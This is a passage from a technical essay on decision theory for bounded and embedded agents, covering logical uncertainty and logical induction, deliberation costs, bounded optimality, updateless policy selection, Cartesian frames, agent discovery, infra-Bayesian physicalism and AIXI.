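Someone who guesses the length of a shortest program is uncertain about a mathematical fact, which standard probability theory doesn't allow. The theory requires that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If D is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) points out that a perfect Bayesian must then be at least as sure of D as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if she has never calculated a digit of π. The assumption that an agent gives probability 1 to everything that follows from what it knows is called logical omniscience.

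An agent's own choice can be a fact of this kind. If the agent runs a deterministic program and knows both the code and the input, its act follows by calculation, so it must be certain of the act before it starts to deliberate. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which this can lead to a contradiction. An agent has two options. The first pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows that it will choose the first, the second is worth 1, so it should choose the second. If it knows that it will choose the second, the second is worth 0, so it should choose the first. An agent that knows its choice in advance therefore cannot choose the better option here.

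Savage described the simpler difficulty in 1967, in a passage quoted in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991). Someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to compute it to comply with his theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year with a weaker requirement, under which P(A) ≤ P(B) has to hold only once the person has worked out that A implies B. Until then, she may treat a mathematically impossible state as possible. This permits doubt about mathematics, but it doesn't determine what probability she should give D before she has a proof, or when she should stop calculating and bet.

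### Paying for thought

The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility "taking into account deliberation costs". Thinking is then one more act to evaluate. Suppose a second buyer offers the seller a contract whose price is set by a long formula. She has the formula and all its inputs, which together determine the price, but she hasn't worked it out. She thinks the price is equally likely to be 330 or 270, and she can still accept 300 from the first buyer. A full calculation would cost her 10 in accountant's fees. A rough one would cost 1 and give the right answer 80% of the time, whether the price is 330 or 270.

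If the rough calculation gives 330, the contract is worth 0.8 × 330 + 0.2 × 270 = 318, so she signs it. Otherwise she takes the 300. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 309.

| | Average price | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 300 without calculating | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Rough calculation | 309 | 1 | 308 |
| Full calculation | 315 | 10 | 305 |

The rough calculation is the best choice, although it will sometimes lead her to sign a bad contract. But to draw up this table, she had to compare the three procedures. If the comparison took time and trouble worth 9 to her, she ends up with 299 on average, less than the 300 she could have taken at once. To find out whether the comparison was worth making, she would need another comparison, which would also take time and trouble.

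Lipman tries to stop this regress. In his example, an agent can take $100 or a sum that is $0 if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can also try to test the number, look for a better test, or buy a book of algorithms. Each new way of deciding brings new uncertainty, such as how long a test will take, and so new ways to reduce it. Even all the finite levels of such procedures together leave some out, such as one that calculates something about the first level, then the second, and so on. Lipman therefore continues the sequence past the finite levels. He proves that, if no single computation can reveal too much, the sequence eventually reaches a set of options that already includes every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty about those options. The agent then chooses the option in that set that looks best to him.

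This answers the objection that a limited reasoner can't consistently be modeled as choosing the best decision procedure. Lipman stresses that the theorist goes through the infinite sequence and the agent doesn't have to. But the theorem takes as given how good each procedure looks to the agent, and those impressions may be badly wrong. So it doesn't help the seller estimate that her rough calculation is right 80% of the time.

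Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, build the cost into the utility function. The agent chooses a Turing machine, which is a mathematical model of a computer program, and the expected utility of machine M is

EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) · u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t)), summed over states s and inputs t.

Here M(s, t) is the machine's output and C(M, s, t) is its complexity, which may be its running time. Both depend on the state because the agent can be unsure what the machine will return and how long it will take. In one of their examples, someone is asked whether a number is prime. She gains $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for passing. If she thinks primes and non-primes are equally likely, guessing earns nothing on average, so she should pass unless a test takes little enough computation. Only about 4% of numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime,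 so if the number was chosen at random from that range, a machine that always answers "not prime" takes one step and earns about $925 on average. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) adds an intermediate choice, a "quick-and-dirty" test that passes if it finds no answer soon.

Halpern and Pass can also use the model to calculate the value of information that reveals nothing new about the available prizes. Suppose a valuable secret is in a safe with a combination of 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't reveal the secret, but it reduces the search from about a trillion combinations to about a million. This information seems worthless in ordinary decision theory, but in the model it has value to someone with a slow computer.

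Their formula gives strange results if the agent may choose a machine after seeing the number. For any given number, one of the fastest machines prints the correct answer without computing anything. All the difficulty then lies in choosing that machine, and *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) acknowledges that the framework doesn't count the work of choosing it.

Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives the problem to the designer instead of the agent. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine has a higher expected utility in the environments where the agent will work. A chess computer cannot find the perfect move every time before its clock runs out, but among the programs that fit in its memory, at least one has the best expected results. The program doesn't have to justify each step of its reasoning, because the designer has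 already compared whole programs.

Russell and Subramanian can find the best program for simple machines. Their main example is a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. If each second of computation carries a fixed penalty, the best program is the rule with the highest quality minus its total penalty. If the deadline is uncertain, a rule's value is instead its quality multiplied by the probability that it finishes in time. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds. A rule with quality 0.7 that takes seven seconds finishes in time with probability 0.3, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A rule with quality 0.5 that takes five seconds is worth more, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

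Unlike perfect rationality, bounded optimality is a standard that some program always meets. But finding that program can take far more computation than running it, and the designer must know what environments to expect. The regress therefore stops only if a designer does this work for the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the designer may also face the self-reference problems that the definition was meant to avoid, for example if other agents predict the design.

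### Prices for mathematical claims

Hacking left open what probability to assign to a sentence before a proof is found. Garrabrant and colleagues address this question by treating probabilities as prices in a market that opens every day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences.

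A trader is a rule that determines what to buy and sell from the prices so far. The rule must run in polynomial time, and its trades must vary continuously with the prices. On each day, the trader's position has a value under every assignment of true or false to sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with everything proved by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed level but can rise without limit. A market that no trader exploits satisfies the logical induction criterion and is called a logical inductor.

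For example, suppose the market keeps pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 15 cents for ever larger n. If 7s make up a tenth of the digits, a trader who sells one share of each gains 5 cents a share on average. The trader can limit its losses by keeping its bets small relative to its winnings, while its gains grow without end. The price must therefore approach 10 cents if nobody can predict the digits efficiently. Or suppose a sentence and its negation each cost 45 cents. A trader who buys one share of each spends 90 cents and makes 10 cents, because exactly one of the shares is worth $1, even if neither sentence is ever proved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would only estimate whether sentences are provable. Valuing traders' positions under every consistent assignment of truth values lets sentences that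 can never be proved or refuted have sensible prices.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm satisfies the criterion. Each day, it combines the traders under limited budgets and looks for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. They also come to reflect many patterns before the theorem prover can confirm them. For instance, if a program only ever returns numbers in a certain range, the prices come to reflect this before every output is known. The market can price claims about its own prices. The price of "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" approaches 50 cents over a sequence of such sentences, and because trades must be continuous, no trader can profit from tiny movements around that figure.

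These guarantees provide very little assurance about a single decision. If someone replaces the first million days of prices with nonsense, the market still satisfies the criterion, because gains over finitely many days are bounded. The seller has to sign or refuse her contract on one of those days. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently, has poor bounds on how fast it improves, and doesn't choose what to think about. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory provides no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a given task. Even good prices for mathematical claims don't supply lotteries for acts, since an agent can still misestimate an act it never takes.

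### Learning from promises

Oesterheld and colleagues describe an agent that faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1 for that option only. Their approach abandons the attempt to say what reward the other options would have given. The agent also considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a number, called a promise, to that option.

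A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements. First, it must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If e_t is its estimate and r_t its reward in round t, the average of e_t − r_t must either have a limit no greater than zero or stay below zero. Second, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must repeatedly test it by following its recommendation. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the tests give evidence that it promises too much, meaning that the sum of reward minus promise over the tests falls without limit.

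Neither requirement is worth much without the other. An agent could satisfy the first by always estimating zero, and the second by making its estimates so high that it never has to reject a hypothesis. To see how they work together, suppose each round offers a choice between a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π and a known sum x, and the agent can't predict the digits better than chance. Following the hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always yields x, so the agent can estimate less than x only finitely often. Following "take the digit, and expect 0.49" yields more than 0.49 on average, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49, and the same argument works for any number below 1/2. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn the larger of x and 1/2 on average. To do this, it must nearly always take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the sum when x is above 1/2.

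An auction among the hypotheses produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the balance of its account. The agent follows the highest bidder, deducts the promised reward from that bidder's account and adds the reward it actually receives. Every account also gets a small allowance that never stops but becomes negligible per round, so even a hypothesis that has emptied its account will eventually be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computation than its hypotheses, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

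The same rules handle the option that pays 1 only if the agent doesn't take it. Each time the agent tries that option it gets 0, so it learns to take the certain 1/2. Standard learning theory would count this as a failure, because in every round the other option would have paid 1/2 more. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the hypothesis "take one box, and expect $1,000,000" is correct every time it is tested. When the agent tests "take both, and expect $1,001,000", it gets $1,000,000 less than predicted, so it learns to one-box. This shows that an agent can reach a definite policy in such problems without a supposition rule. It won't persuade a two-boxer, whose argument depends on what the other choice would have paid, which the theory leaves undefined.

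Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two of these agents play each other, they can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both, on average, more than each could guarantee alone. In the prisoner's dilemma from the hidden-minority problem, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. The agents can therefore settle into mutual cooperation, even though each cares only about the current round. This can happen if they tend to experiment with defection in the same rounds, because defecting then usually yields only 1. But the theorem also covers a pattern in which they cooperate once in a thousand rounds and otherwise defect, since both then average slightly more than 1, so the two requirements allow cooperation without making it likely.

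Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could give the right odds for every bet on a mathematical conjecture. Their theory doesn't require an agent to treat the digits of π as even bets at first, and it sets no bound on how many rounds the agent may take to learn to do so. The seller, who sells only one flat, can't rely on a guarantee that holds only in the limit.

### Which mathematics should the earlier standpoint know?

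The one-boxing result also depends on a predictor that the hypotheses can't simulate. Suppose the predictor is slow enough that a hypothesis can compute, before the agent chooses, what is in the opaque box. The hypothesis recommends taking both boxes and promises exactly what they contain. Because this promise is always correct, the agent must learn to earn that much on average, which requires taking both boxes nearly every time. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty, so the agent gets only $1,000 a round, like the agent that could simulate Omega.

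Choosing a policy in advance fails as a remedy if the earlier standpoint is logically omniscient. The slow predictor's output is a mathematical fact about his program, so a standard prior already assigns it probability 1, and from that standpoint taking both boxes always looks better by $1,000. Counterfactual mugging has the same difficulty if Omega replaces the coin with the parity of a remote digit of π. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 to someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but −$100 under a prior that assigns probability 1 to the unfavourable answer. To get the benefit of the policy, an agent must be updateless about logical facts as well as observations, which means judging policies as if it had not yet done certain calculations.

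The agent can't ignore all of mathematics, because it needs arithmetic to calculate the $4,950. If Omega had used the first digit of π, few people would think the agent should pretend not to know that it is 3. The earlier standpoint must stop applying somewhere between that digit and one that no computer could reach.

*Predictable Exploration* proposes using the logical induction market to choose in two stages. The agent runs the market for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market for much longer and applies the policy to what it has learned. Suppose the slow predictor can run the market for 10 days and the agent can run it for 1,000. If the agent chooses its policy on day 10, the predictor can work out what that policy is. The best policy on that day may well be "take one box, whatever I calculate later", because the box tends to be full for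 agents with this policy. On day 1,000, the agent calculates that the box is full and still takes only one box. Jessica Taylor, in a comment on Chris Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018), describes this as committing early in logical time, so that even a predictor with little computing power can know the policy.

The agent can still use its later calculations, because a policy can depend on their results. But the number of policies grows very quickly with the number of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts can turn out in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies for choosing between two acts, and the agent has to compare them when it knows least. It also has to anticipate which facts will matter.

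The essay calls its method a "hackish version of logical updatelessness", mainly because of the choice of day. Prices on a very early day may be nonsense, and the agent would then commit to a policy based on them. On a late day, the market may already have priced in the prediction or the digit. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski looks for a principled way to avoid both risks, and Richard Ngo suggests using an even earlier market to decide how long to run the one that chooses the policy. This brings back the deliberation regress in a worse form, since each earlier market has less trustworthy prices. No single day will suit every problem either, because a faster predictor can follow the market for longer and a harder digit stays unknown for longer.

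Later formal work has made progress on neighbouring questions. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches results about when an agent would keep its own decision procedure over time, a property called tiling. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle to such results for agents that act only on proofs, but the new results concern agents that maximise expected utility, including several updateless ones. They would help to show that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself, but such an agent could still have chosen its policy at the wrong time.

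*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests a learning agent against a predictor that reads its policy. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α expects one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. Moving from certain two-boxing to certain one-boxing raises the expected contents by $10 × (2α − 1), which equals the $1 that one-boxing gives up when α is 0.55. One-boxing is the better policy only above that accuracy, and the agent chooses correctly on both sides of it. But the agent had full information about the rewards, and the predictor's rule was a simple formula, so the agent never had to decide what to do with a prediction it could calculate for itself.

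## Can the agent and its options be found in a physical description of the world?

The predictor's formula in that experiment contained a variable for the agent's policy, so it showed exactly how the agent's choice affected the box. A physical description of a world has no such variable. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the world is a grid of square cells, each live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns of cells can work as computers, so suppose one of them is deciding whether to sell a flat, and we know the rule, the first state of the grid and a utility function for its histories. To advise the pattern, we would have to know which cells belong to it, what it could do, and what would follow from each option. But the rule produces a single history from that first state, and in it the pattern does only one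 thing.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a smaller example called the Heating Up game. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Alexei, who in Demski and Garrabrant's picture only chooses inputs to a function, would face two buttons worth 1 and 10. A physical agent produces heat when it calculates, so it can take all ten prizes only if its hardware can finish the calculation and stay cool. A list of the agent's inputs and outputs doesn't show whether its hardware can do this.

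### Marked and unmarked problems

Most decision problems avoid these questions by marking which part of the world is the agent. In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, for example, the world is a deterministic program, `world()`, that calls another program, `agent()`, and returns a utility. Anyone who reads the code can see each place where the agent's choice matters. If a problem describes only the universe, without marking the agent, the solver has to find those places.

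Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* shows how easily an agent can miss a program equivalent to itself. In one version of Newcomb's problem, `world()` calls `agent()` twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to make the choice. Nesov then replaces the first call with `agent2()`, a program that always returns the same answer as `agent()` but has completely different code. An agent that looks for its own code will find only the second call. It will treat the contents of the box as fixed, take both boxes and get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Nesov concludes that a problem shouldn't specify how the outcome depends on the agent, and that the agent should work this out by proving what the world program returns for each of its own possible outputs. Such a proof can reveal the link to `agent2()`. But this method can also produce the spurious proofs that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10,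 and the agent may run out of time before it finds any proof.

No method can find every copy of the agent in every world. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a given program returns the same answer as the agent. For any program q, we could write a new program that runs q and, if q stops, returns the agent's answer. The new program matches the agent exactly when q stops, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program.

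A time limit makes the check possible but causes another problem, which Soares describes for an agent that learns about its world. Suppose the agent considers only worlds that take at most t steps of computation between one observation and the next. Testing all these worlds takes the agent more than t steps, and any world that contains the agent has to carry out those steps. So none of the worlds it considers can contain it, and it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

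Finding all the copies may not be enough either. In *Identity and quining in UDT*, Kosoy describes an "anti-Newcomb" problem in which Omega simulates an agent following UDT, whoever is actually playing, and fills the opaque box if that agent takes one box. A UDT agent recognises its own code in the simulation, takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while an agent following CDT takes both and gets $1,001,000. Kosoy concludes that an agent should not identify itself by its source code alone. She proposes that it also consider its origin by asking what program its designer should have written. Readers replied that someone can construct such a problem against any decision procedure, and Kosoy hopes only for a theory that is best for some reasonable class of problems.

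### Cartesian frames

Another approach is to accept that someone has to draw the line between agent and world, and to study what follows from drawing it in different places. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of worlds W as a set A of things the agent can choose, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function that takes each pair to a world. A finite frame is a table. For the seller, it might be this:

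| | Prices rise | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | w₁ | w₂ |
| Wait | w₃ | w₄ |

An event is a set of worlds. The agent can ensure an event if some row has all its worlds in the event, and can prevent it if some row has none. The seller can ensure that she sells now, {w₁, w₂}, by choosing the first row, and can prevent it by choosing the second. She can neither ensure nor prevent a rise, {w₁, w₃}, because each row contains one world where prices rise and one where they fall. She can ensure that she sells now or prices rise, {w₁, w₂, w₃}, by choosing the first row, but she can't prevent it, because the second row also contains one of these worlds, w₃.

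The same four worlds also fit other frames. If we swap rows and columns, the agent is the market, which can ensure a rise but not a sale. We can also keep the columns and change the rows:

| | Prices rise | Prices fall |
|---|---|---|
| Suit the market | w₃ | w₂ |
| Defy the market | w₁ | w₄ |

This agent can ensure that it sells only if prices fall, but it can't ensure that it sells. The frame poorly describes someone who can't foresee prices, but it is consistent with the list of worlds. If we ignore the order of the rows and of the columns, there are six ways to put four worlds into a two-by-two table.

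Frames can also represent what an agent can observe. She can observe an event if, for any two of her rows, she has a third that matches the first row when the event happens and the second when it doesn't. In the original table, the seller can't observe prices. If she learns them before she answers, she also has the two rows of the second table, which makes four in all.

It follows that she can never observe an event she controls, meaning one she can both ensure and prevent. Suppose row a ensures the event and row b prevents it. If she could observe the event, she would have a row that matches b when it happens and a when it doesn't. But if the event happened under that row, the world would be one of b's, where the event doesn't happen. If it didn't happen, the world would be one of a's, where it does. No such row can exist, so she can't observe the event. In this formalism, an agent's choice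 can't depend on a prior observation of that choice, which resembles Levi's view that deliberating agents don't predict their own acts.

This definition of control is strict. If we add a column in which a gas explosion destroys the flat before the seller can answer, both rows contain the same world, w₅. No event can then include every world in one row and none in the other, so she controls nothing. The formalism lets us avoid this by assuming that the explosion doesn't happen, which deletes the column.

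Frames also allow changes in the level of detail. In an example from Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, someone can either ask for chocolate or not, and there are four possible environments: only oranges, only apples, oranges and chocolate, or apples and chocolate. If she values chocolate at 3 and any fruit at 2, and cares about nothing else, the environments with apples duplicate those with oranges, so the frame needs only two columns, one with chocolate and one without. Garrabrant and his coauthors hope this will help with Savage's problem of small worlds.

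The theory also covers subagents, which are agents that are parts of other agents. If the seller owns the flat with her sister and both must sign, we can draw one frame for the pair and another for the seller alone, in which her sister's signature is part of the environment. A seller who has promised not to sell below 310 is also a subagent of the seller who made no promise, because her frame has fewer rows. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild prove that we can get from an agent to any of its subagents in two steps, first removing options and then moving some of the remaining choices into the environment.

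The theory doesn't determine which frame to use, and in Newcomb's problem, choosing a frame means choosing between the arguments for taking one box and for taking both. If the predictor is never wrong, the only possible worlds are "one box, full" and "two boxes, empty". These fit a frame with two rows and one column, in which the agent controls the contents of the box. A frame with separate columns for a full and an empty box needs two more worlds, in which the predictor is wrong, and its agent doesn't control the contents. The theory also assumes that an agent can freely choose any row, so it can't explain what makes a physical pattern able to choose. It has no probabilities yet, so it can list an agent's options but can't attach lotteries to them.

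### An agent that its universe computes

A frame keeps the agent formally separate from its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes this separation in two stages. In the first, the environment can read and rewrite the agent's program and memory, but an outside machine still runs the program. In the second, the environment runs the program too, so the agent is just the contents of a region of the universe's memory, such as a square of cells in the Game of Life.

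Let πₜ be the contents of this region at time t, and let ρ give the probability of its next contents given all the earlier ones. The value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)], summed over all possible πₜ.

Here u is the utility of the history so far, and γₜ is the weight given to time t. The best agent is the initial program π₁ with the highest value among programs up to a fixed length in bits. Without this length limit, the best program might be infinitely long. The theory doesn't need a limit on computing time, because the universe determines how much computation the agent gets.

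In one of their examples, the agent contains a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 for each step in which the heart survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy the heart. Suppose a glider comes with probability 0.5. A simple pattern lasts 100 steps if it comes and 1,000 if it doesn't, so it survives 550 steps on average. A more complicated pattern dodges gliders but breaks down after 700 steps. The second has higher expected utility, and nobody had to list its options or define what would happen if it did something else. If it reasons about itself, it does so only as far as this helps it survive.

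The theory avoids those questions by moving the choice to whoever picks the initial program, who Orseau and Ring write is the only one making a genuine choice. The alternatives are the initial programs, each with an ordinary probability distribution over histories. As with bounded optimality, this is useful to a designer but not to a pattern already in the grid. The designer is also part of the universe, so the original question applies to her too. The theory also doesn't define where the agent ends. The border between agent and environment may blur after the first step, so πₜ is better understood as a window onto the part of the universe that the utility function scores.

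In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of being embedded, but doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. This criticism seems fair, since nothing in the formula requires the best pattern to perceive, decide or learn. If a thick wall of cells protects the heart best, then the wall is the best agent. Orseau and Ring also prove that, once the environment contains the agent's code, for every agent there is an environment that rewards all agents except that one, so no agent is best in every environment. Which agent is best therefore depends heavily on ρ. Soares objects that ρ already describes our beliefs about the universe, so the theory does little to explain how an agent inside the universe could form such beliefs. Orseau and Ring themselves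 say that we know far too little about ρ.

A more recent model, from *The World Is Bigger!* (2025), assumes more. It defines an embedded agent as an automaton, a simple kind of machine, that the environment simulates. The environment must be able to simulate any algorithm and confine any finite computation to a bounded region. These conditions guarantee that the environment can contain agents, but we would still need a rule for reading an automaton's states from the cells to recognise an agent in a given grid.

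### Testing whether a system would adapt

If we can experiment on a system, we may be able to tell which parts of it are agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

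Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. If the experimenter reverses the probabilities of where the cheese is, a mouse that learns this will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice gets so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side.

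To represent this, Kenton and colleagues use causal graphs with extra variables for mechanisms. Graphs of this kind can also represent CDT, EDT and FDT as different operations. The mouse's direction, its position and whether it gets the cheese are ordinary variables. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the rule for placing the cheese. For each pair of mechanisms, the experimenter changes one and records whether the other responds while the rest are held fixed.

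More tests show what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It responds to the cheese's location for the cheese's own sake, but only while its choice of direction has some effect. The algorithm therefore labels the direction a decision and the cheese a utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method correctly identifies every decision and utility under five assumptions. The most demanding are that agents choose optimally after every intervention and that the experimenter can make each variable depend in any way they choose on the variables that influence it.

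The results depend on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so on its own it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The results also depend on the level of detail. In one machine-learning design, an "actor" picks actions using the reward predictions of a "critic". A detailed graph of this system shows two agents with different goals, while a coarser graph shows one.

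The experimenter must begin with a list of variables and a way to measure and change each one. She also has to change the mechanisms in ways the system can notice. Telling a person about the change is usually enough. With the mouse, she has to repeat the trial until the mouse has learned the new arrangement, and measuring its decision rule exactly would take infinitely many trials. In the Game of Life, she would have to know which cells make up the mouse, the ice and the cheese before she could run any test, and someone inside the grid couldn't rerun history. The method turns a causal description into a decision problem, but it can't supply the causal description. The decision problem also needs a supposition rule before it yields a lottery for each act.

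### Which programs is the universe running?

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, start from the agent's program instead of a list of physical variables. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both what programs return and the state of the physical world. Hypotheses may use different physics, so one can describe atoms and another quantum fields. An operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which programs the universe runs under each hypothesis. An agent that knows its own code can use the result to locate itself.

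The two calculators that show 7336 illustrate this. Suppose an agent hasn't worked out 6288 + 1048 and considers several possible answers. If a device would display whichever answer was correct, it is computing the sum, but if it would display 7336 regardless, the number may just be painted on. An agent that is certain of the answer from the start can't distinguish the devices this way, because both show 7336 in every case it considers.

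The theory therefore has to leave open what programs return. It does so with infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions and the agent judges each policy by the distribution under which it does worst. Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that she developed infra-Bayesianism for agents that can't assume realizability. Using sets here also avoids a problem with the bridge transform, which would imply, more or less, that every program is always running if each hypothesis were a single distribution. The agent must also leave its own future behaviour open in this way, or it can't meaningfully consider acts it won't take.

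This lets the agent find itself without anyone specifying where it is. The theory treats the agent as a program, so a run of that program inside a predictor counts as the agent, just as a run inside a robot does. One-boxers want this result in Newcomb's problem, but Kosoy's own objection to identifying agents by their source code may apply here too.

But the theory restricts what an agent can want. Its utility function must depend on which programs run and what they return, because the physics can differ from one hypothesis to the next. Soares asks how an agent whose goal is to make diamonds, which he defines as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, could find the atoms in an unfamiliar model of physics. A physicalist agent doesn't have to find them, but someone must first restate its goal in terms of computations. This is natural for someone who cares only about minds and thinks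 that minds are computations, but harder for someone who cares about diamonds or a flat near a good school.

A second restriction is the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional program can never make things worse. The agent must therefore consider a universe that runs a happy life and a life of constant pain at least as good as one that runs only the same happy life, though most people would disagree. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every solution she knew meant accepting some strange philosophical conclusion. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) calls the principle the theory's biggest limitation and offers new definitions that remove it. The other restriction remains, because the new version still holds that something exists if the universe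 runs the right computation.

### What each proposal must be given

| Proposal | What someone must supply | What it works out |
|---|---|---|
| Proving what a world program returns | the code of the agent and the world | the result of each output, if it finds a proof |
| Cartesian frames | the worlds, the agent's choices and the environment's | what the agent can ensure, prevent and observe |
| Orseau and Ring | ρ, a utility function, time weights and a length limit | the best initial program |
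| Kenton and colleagues | variables, and ways to measure and change them | which variables are decisions and which are utilities |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | the agent's code, a set of hypotheses and a utility function over computations | whether the universe runs the agent |

Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closest to solving the unmarked problem, since it requires the agent's program but not its location. This requirement is reasonable for a designer who wrote the program, or for a machine that can read its own code. But people have no such code to read, and the cells of a grid aren't labeled with the program they implement.

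Combining the proposals, for instance by using experiments to find the decisions and then putting them into a frame, would give the frame's rows some basis in what a system actually does. But the experiments need variables, and choosing them already divides the world into parts. In the Game of Life, a single cell is a poor choice of variable because a pattern that moves across the grid soon leaves it. "The state of the pattern, wherever it is" would be better, but defining that variable requires already being able to recognise the pattern.

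## What has been proved about agents that are part of their environment?

Most theorems about embedded agents assume that someone has already identified the agent and divided its history into acts and observations. They concern whether an agent that produces part of this history can learn to predict it and act well. Nearly all of them are about modified versions of AIXI, which, like Alexei, is separate from its environment.

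### AIXI

At each step AIXI performs an act and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a program can generate, where an environment is a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history so far and the latest act. Each environment ν has a positive weight w(ν), larger for shorter programs. AIXI's prediction is the mixture

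ξ(percepts ‖ acts) = Σ w(ν) · ν(percepts ‖ acts), summed over all environments ν.

It then takes the act with the highest expected sum of future rewards under ξ, assuming it will also choose the best act at every later step. Later rewards count for less, so the sum is finite. The acts appear only to the right of the double bar, because AIXI assigns them no probabilities. No environment it considers can rewrite its program or contain anything that works out what it will do.

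AIXI is harder to compute than any of these environments. A program can approximate ξ from below by running more environments for longer, but it can never determine how large the remaining error is. To get the probability of the next percept, AIXI must divide one value of ξ by another. It must then compare the values of acts that may be tied or may differ by less than the remaining error. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that even a program that could keep revising its answer would not always settle on AIXI's choice. The first AIXI therefore does not consider any environment that contains a second AIXI, and nothing guarantees that the two would learn to predict each other.

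By definition, no policy has a higher expected reward under ξ than AIXI's. But ξ depends on the choice of weights. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that, for any small ε, there are other weights, also covering every environment, under which AIXI scores at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best policy scores at least 1 − ε. With suitable weights, even an agent that never does anything comes within ε of the best score.

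### Evidence from one act or from a whole policy

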